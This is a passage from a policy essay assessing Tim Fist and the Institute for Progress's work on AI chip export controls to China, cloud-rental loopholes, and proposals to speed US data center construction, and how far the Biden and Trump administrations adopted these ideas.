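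In his smuggling paper with Grunewald, Fist also argues that DeepSeek's models were a poor test of the later, stricter chip controls. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023 and which were only 10 to 30 percent slower than the chips available elsewhere.

The next dispute was over the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with those stricter controls. It is relatively weak for training but very good for inference. *The H20 Problem*, which Fist co-wrote and the Institute for Progress published on April 15, 2025, warned that Nvidia was about to ship over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies. Fist and his co-authors argued that the government could already stop these sales under rules that restrict the supply of chips for Chinese supercomputers. They wrote that Tencent had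 very likely violated these rules by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

Nvidia disclosed that same day that the government had restricted H20 sales. The report therefore came too late to have caused the decision, and other analysts had been making the same case, as in ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*. The next day, Fist called the restriction overdue, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), a summary of an interview. The restriction lasted about three months, until the administration let sales resume in July. The administration later arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

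In October 2025 it was unclear whether President Trump would approve exports of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chip. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, with Fist as the fourth author, pointed out that the chip would offer half the performance of the flagship B300 at half the price. A Chinese company could therefore buy twice as many and get about the same computing power for the same money. According to GeokHub's *Exporting Nvidia’s Blackwell Chip to China Could Erode U.S. AI Edge*, which quotes Fist, the United States would have about 30 times China's AI computing capacity in 2026 without exports of powerful chips and about 4 times with moderate exports, while larger exports could bring China level or put it ahead.

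The paper got a lot of attention. CSIS made a podcast episode about it, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Khan at length in *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*. In early November, Trump said that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025). Fist wanted this outcome, and the paper was well timed. But members of Congress and others were lobbying for the same result, and Trump did not credit the paper in that statement.

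Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China was a clear defeat for IFP. On December 7, 2025, IFP published a report on the effects of selling the chip, and Trump announced the next day that he would allow the sales. The H200 is older than the Blackwell chips but about six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). In March 2026, IFP published a study of whether making H200s for China would leave fewer chips for American customers.

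So far the defeat has had less effect than it could have. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number of chips China can buy matters far more than which model they are. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November 2026. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smugglers brought in seven times as many chips in 2025 alone. Congress may also put part of Fist's position into law by passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would limit chip sales to China.

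### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that can't buy banned chips can often rent them. Megaspeed bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, and rented chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald explains that such rentals are generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China.

Megaspeed also shows how rental and smuggling can overlap. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

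A know-your-customer rule, like those banks already follow, would make it harder to rent chips anonymously. Before renting them out, a cloud provider would have to identify the customer and its owners and check whether any of them are on a government blacklist. Some versions also require reports on very large jobs. Providers already track how many chips each customer uses and for how long for billing, so they don't need to read the customer's data to flag a job big enough to train an advanced model.

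Fist helped draw attention to cloud rental in *Foreign Policy*, but he did not originate the rule that cloud providers must verify their foreign customers. A January 2021 executive order, issued more than two years before his article, directed the Commerce Department to impose that rule on American providers, mainly to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made a detailed case for using such checks on AI developers. The checks in Fist's own smuggling papers mostly concern chip buyers rather than cloud customers.

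In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the executive order. It would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have had to verify their customers.

Identification alone would not have stopped Megaspeed's business, because Alibaba was allowed to rent the chips under its own name. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, addresses this by letting the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as well as their export. Senator Tim Scott, whose committee questioned Huang, has since called Chinese developers' remote use of American chips "unacceptable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The AI Overwatch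 Act's coverage of rented chips depends on its final text.

Customers and providers both have reasons to object to a know-your-customer rule. Providers would need to check ownership records in many countries, which would be hardest for small companies. Customers would have to hand over identity documents, and a report on a training run could reveal a company's plans to the government or to anyone who steals the report. Some foreign customers would probably move to providers outside American jurisdiction. A high threshold would reduce these problems, since few customers rent thousands of chips at once, but a company could stay below it by splitting a large job among several providers or shell companies.

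The best argument for reporting is that nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end is about equal to Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling through 2025, and the high end is more than thirteen times that estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs something like a know-your-customer scheme just to see how companies get around existing rules.

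### Whether chip policy should be security policy

Some critics reject the premise of all these measures and object to securitization, the political treatment of an issue as a security threat, which justifies measures that ordinary policy would not. Phenomenal World (2025) criticized the White House's AI Action Plan on these grounds, noting its insistence on security against China and its tagline, "Winning the Race".

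That criticism is aimed at American policy as a whole, but it also fits Fist's work. He told the House subcommittee that the United States must "outmaneuver China in a race for AI superiority", and he and Grunewald put "National Security Priority" in the title of their smuggling paper. In his defense, much of the same testimony is about making AI models more reliable and easier to understand, which would be useful even if the United States had no rival. He also said that controls were no substitute for competing, which may reassure people who worry about American complacency but not those who think the competition itself is dangerous.

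Other critics argue that the controls are self-defeating. Huang has called them a failure and said they cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He also predicts that Chinese researchers will use Chinese chips instead. James Lewis argues in *H200* that heavy-handed controls have repeatedly hurt American industry since the 1980s because officials underestimated other countries' ability to develop their own technology. Both criticize the government's policy rather than Fist's research, and Huang has a financial interest.

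Fist's smuggling estimates are some of the best evidence that chips get past the export controls. He and Grunewald conclude that the government should enforce the controls better, since they still constrain Chinese companies. Their conclusion is reasonable if smuggling accounts for a tenth of the training compute China acquires, their median estimate for 2024, but harder to defend if the share is a third or more and keeps growing despite better enforcement.

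Chinese substitutes are still far behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. These figures are good evidence that Huawei can't soon replace Nvidia. They don't rule out that the controls have sped Huawei up, because nobody knows how much it would have invested if Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

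Grunewald and Fist reply to the concern about lost sales that American demand is strong enough for Nvidia to sell the chips at home. Their argument holds only while chips are scarce. If supply catches up with demand, each lost Chinese sale will cost the company money that it could have spent on research.

Controls can also alienate friendly countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that allies such as Poland and the Baltic states would resent a Biden administration rule that limited chip exports to much of the world. Trump later decided to cancel the rule. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* suggests a way to reduce the damage. If exporters could prove that chips sent to Abu Dhabi or Singapore had stayed there, Washington could safely relax its license requirements for those markets. Fist had proposed a similar bargain in 2024, with easier exports in return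 for secure chips.

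## Building data centers in the United States

Export controls limit how much computing power China can get. Fist also wants the United States to build more computing power of its own, faster than the US power grid and permitting rules currently allow. IFP's *Compute in America* (2024) introduced a three-part series whose goals were to build the next AI data centers at home, power them with new energy technologies, and protect the AI models inside them from theft. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on how to build a data center. Fist wrote the other two with Arnab Datta, another director at IFP.

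### Why power is the bottleneck

In the second part, which IFP published in October 2024, Fist and Datta start from the growth in compute used to train the largest AI models, which had been about fivefold a year for 15 years. Developers can use fewer chips if they train for longer or use each chip more efficiently, but Fist and Datta calculated that this could shrink the necessary cluster (a group of linked chips working on one job) by a factor of 11 at most, which offsets only 18 months of growth. They expected the largest clusters to need about a million chips and 5 gigawatts (GW) of power by 2030, as much as several nuclear plants produce. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly needed 25,000 chips and 0.03 GW.

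Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost. According to IFP's *Special Compute Zones*, the third part of the series, a data center built around Nvidia's H100 cost about $11,250 per chip per year over a four-year life, while the power for each chip cost about $550. An idle chip wastes far more money than expensive electricity, so owners want power around the clock and as soon as possible. But a new transmission line takes ten years on average, and much of that time is spent getting permits. Fist and Datta therefore advised developers to generate power on site.

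Their forecast of a national shortage is less well supported. They warned that AI's power demand could grow by more than 130 GW worldwide by 2030, while American generating capacity would grow by only 30 GW, and concluded that most new AI data centers would have to be built abroad. But 130 GW was the highest of their five estimates, and the lowest, from Goldman Sachs, was about 20 GW. They also compared global demand with American supply, although companies would build some data centers abroad anyway to be near their users.

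Fist and Datta gave three reasons to care where data centers are built. The country that hosts the largest clusters would capture much of AI's economic value. The US government could more easily oversee developers who trained their models at home. American intelligence agencies could also better protect those models from foreign hackers. The Gulf states were the main competitors, since they had cheap energy and sovereign wealth funds that could pay for construction.

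### Faster permits in return for better security

The third part, published in February 2025, proposed "special compute zones", areas where the government would help companies build clusters of at least 5 GW. Suitable places included old coal sites, land near nuclear plants, and federal land with ample underground heat. A White House "czar" would coordinate the agencies.

Building on federal land frees a developer from many local rules but triggers the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires an environmental analysis before an agency approves or funds a major project. Lawsuits over the analysis can add years of delay. Fist and Datta wanted more categorical exclusions, which exempt activities with little environmental effect from longer reviews. If the Energy Department excluded design work and early purchases, for example, it could pay out part of a loan before the whole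 project had passed review.

Fist and Datta also wanted the president to use the Defense Production Act, which lets him intervene in the economy to secure supplies for national defense. He could move data centers to the front of the queue for gas turbines and transformers. The act also allows federal lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law". They thought this provision could probably override some of NEPA's procedures, but acknowledged that this would break with current practice.

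Natural gas would supply much of the early power, because developers can build a gas plant in as little as three years. Gas plants are a risky long-term investment, since they take up to 20 years to pay for themselves and AI chips last about four. Fist and Datta were optimistic about enhanced geothermal power, in which drillers fracture hot rock and pump water through it. Three wells produce about 10 megawatts, so a 5-gigawatt cluster would need 1,500 wells. The oil and gas industry could drill that many within five years, but nobody had yet shown that the technology worked on the scale of a large power plant.

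In return for this help, developers would have to protect their models against the most capable foreign hackers. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that spend the money on training, so each company has a reason to spend too little on security. Fist and Datta hoped that faster permits and cheaper finance would make up for the cost. Their proposed conditions drew on existing standards for defense contractors and government cloud services. Federal agencies would also screen staff and test data centers with simulated attacks.

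### What two presidents adopted

On January 14, 2025, three weeks before IFP published its full plan, President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an order that offered developers federal sites for data centers on strict terms. IFP wrote that parts of its agenda had "already begun", but that the order had no adequate plan for permits and scarce equipment, that its clean-power rule excluded ordinary gas plants, and that its security standards were too weak. IFP asked President Trump for a new order that would fix all three problems.

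Trump signed an executive order on data centers on July 23, 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), allowed gas power and eased permitting but did not use the Defense Production Act. It also revoked Biden's order, including its security conditions, and put no similar conditions on developers, which was the opposite of what IFP had asked for on security.

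The Action Plan made similar recommendations. It called for new NEPA exclusions, according to Sidley's *White House AI Action Plan Signals Environmental Regulation Reform for Data Centers* (2025), and for lighter air and water rules, according to another law firm, Davis Polk. Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025) adds that the plan favored "dispatchable" power plants, which can run on demand.

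| IFP's proposal | Biden order | Action Plan | Trump order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones for clusters of at least 5 GW | At least three Defense and three Energy Department sites, if possible | Federal land for large data centers | Federal land for projects that add over 100 MW of demand or meet other tests |
| NEPA exclusions and emergency powers | Faster processing, with permits by the end of 2025 | New exclusions and lighter air and water rules | New exclusions and easier review of federally financed projects |
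| Gas first, then geothermal and nuclear | New clean power, matched hourly to demand | Dispatchable power | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal |
| Federal finance for new kinds of power plant | Developers pay all costs | Power-market reforms | Loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Security conditions for developers | Security standards and cooperation on model evaluations | High-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies | No conditions |

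In the plan's section on permits, the government promises to streamline them "while Guaranteeing Security", as the American Public Power Association quotes it. The high-security data centers also resemble a pilot project that IFP (2025) recommended in its March submission to the White House. But improving security at the government's own data centers doesn't oblige private developers to do the same.

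### How much credit IFP can claim

The evidence that IFP influenced Biden's order is suggestive but weak. Fist and Datta had sketched the zones twelve weeks earlier and had already proposed tying faster permits to minimum security requirements, a fairly distinctive combination that the order also contained. But their October report mentions a White House meeting where officials and companies had discussed permitting help and a new task force, so the government was already working on the problem.

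Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on the order, discussed it with Fist and Datta in ChinaTalk's *Energy*. He explained that officials had seen AI's demand for power growing exponentially, without mentioning IFP. The interview shows that the three had similar views and were in contact by early 2025. IFP described the order as a start on its agenda but did not claim to have caused it.

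The link to Trump's order is weaker still. IFP let the government reuse the text of its submission "without attribution", so the lack of credit isn't evidence against influence. One provision addresses a problem that IFP had described, which is that NEPA delays federal loans. Under the order, agencies presume that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a NEPA review. But IFP had proposed a different remedy, and the order relies on a definition already in the law.

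Many others wanted faster construction. OpenAI had proposed "AI Economic Zones" in a paper that Goetzel dates to fall 2024. An infrastructure report by Anthropic covers federal land, permits, transmission and financing. In July, CNAS (2025) also warned about permitting. Mondaq's *Summary of Trump Administration's Release of AI Action Plan* attributes the initiative to technology leaders who had called for faster permits. In September, the White House released more permitting measures the same day officials met Oracle and several data center companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Rolls Out New Action Plan to Speed AI Development* (2025).

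Industry pressure explains the result better than IFP's influence does. Trump's order gave companies most of the help they wanted and dropped the conditions that would have cost them money. Fist kept promoting both the help and the conditions, including in a chapter for rebuilding.tech's *The Techno Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025). The book also has statements from Senators Todd Young and Bernie Moreno, but this doesn't show that they support his zones.

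### What companies have built

The best evidence of how the buildout has gone comes from the companies' own campuses, since an offer of federal land doesn't mean a data center gets built. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI was about to open a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which gets its power from more than 500 on-site engines instead of the grid. Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. In June 2026 S&P Global put the pipeline of projects that pair data centers with their own power at 180 GW, though it expected only about 50 GW of that within five years.

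Fist and Datta were right about on-site power, but their fear that most construction would move abroad looks too pessimistic so far. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) put spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion for the year and found that the United States dominated the buildout. This doesn't show that either order worked, because NEPA mostly affects projects that use federal land or money, and a company with private land and its own generators may need neither.

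### Objections to the buildout

Some of the environmental criticism concerns the White House's Action Plan rather than IFP's proposals. FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* described the plan as "chipping away at environmental protections", and TechTarget wrote that it would let companies skirt the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. IFP's proposals were more limited, since projects with a NEPA exclusion would still have to obey laws such as the Clean Water Act. Datta told ChinaTalk that he and Fist aimed to streamline procedure and were not proposing "getting out of environmental rules".

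That reply doesn't cover everything they proposed. They also suggested a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act and said the government might be able to override state and local zoning. They suggested keeping some environmental reviews secret, which would make it harder for opponents to sue. People living near a proposed site would have good reason to object to the secrecy, because they couldn't check what the government had found.

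Legal shortcuts could also cause the delays they are meant to prevent. In *Compute in America*, a talk on the plan, Datta (2025) blamed permitting delays on the risk of lawsuits. But Della Rocca warned that national security powers would invite more lawsuits if the government used them carelessly. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*, Beveridge & Diamond also expects litigation over Trump's order, because much of it requires changes to existing regulations. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked Fist and Datta whether a president could use the Defense Production Act to give scarce turbines to a political ally. Datta replied that Congress could add safeguards when it renewed the act.

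Columbia Business School listed rising household electricity bills and local moratoriums among the difficulties facing the buildout in general in January 2026. New on-site plants would partly help with bills, since they don't take power from existing customers. But if data centers got priority for turbines and transformers, utilities would wait longer for this equipment, and their customers might pay for the delay. Biden's order told agencies to keep household prices low and made developers on federal sites pay for the transmission they needed, while Trump's order has no such protection.

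The plan would also give public help to some of the richest companies in the world. Fist and Datta agreed that these companies could afford to invest in energy, but noted that most only sign contracts to buy the power, which leaves someone else with the risk of building an unproven plant. A small nuclear reactor project for a group of Utah utilities collapsed after its developer asked for a price increase of about 50 percent. Public finance is easier to justify for new technologies that others can later use than for a gas plant that a company would have built anyway. The public was supposed to get the security conditions in return for its help, so Trump weakened the case for that help when he dropped them.

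A developer with enough private land and power could have avoided those conditions by declining federal help, so they would have bound only companies that valued the help more than the cost of security. Schneider also objected to the proposed background checks, because American AI labs depend on Chinese researchers. IFP proposed checks only for people with access to sensitive hardware or data at advanced data centers, but at a leading lab that could still be a lot of people.

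Faster construction may also bring dangerous AI sooner, before anyone knows how to control it. Fist and Datta argued that the data centers "will be built somewhere", and that the US government can best oversee those on its own soil. This partly answers the worry, but it supports building in the United States better than it supports building faster. Other countries probably couldn't replace every American project delayed by permits, so faster permits would increase the world's total compute as well as the American share. Oversight also depends on the government's willingness to use its power. Biden's order would have required developers on federal sites to work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating their models, but Trump's order removed that requirement.
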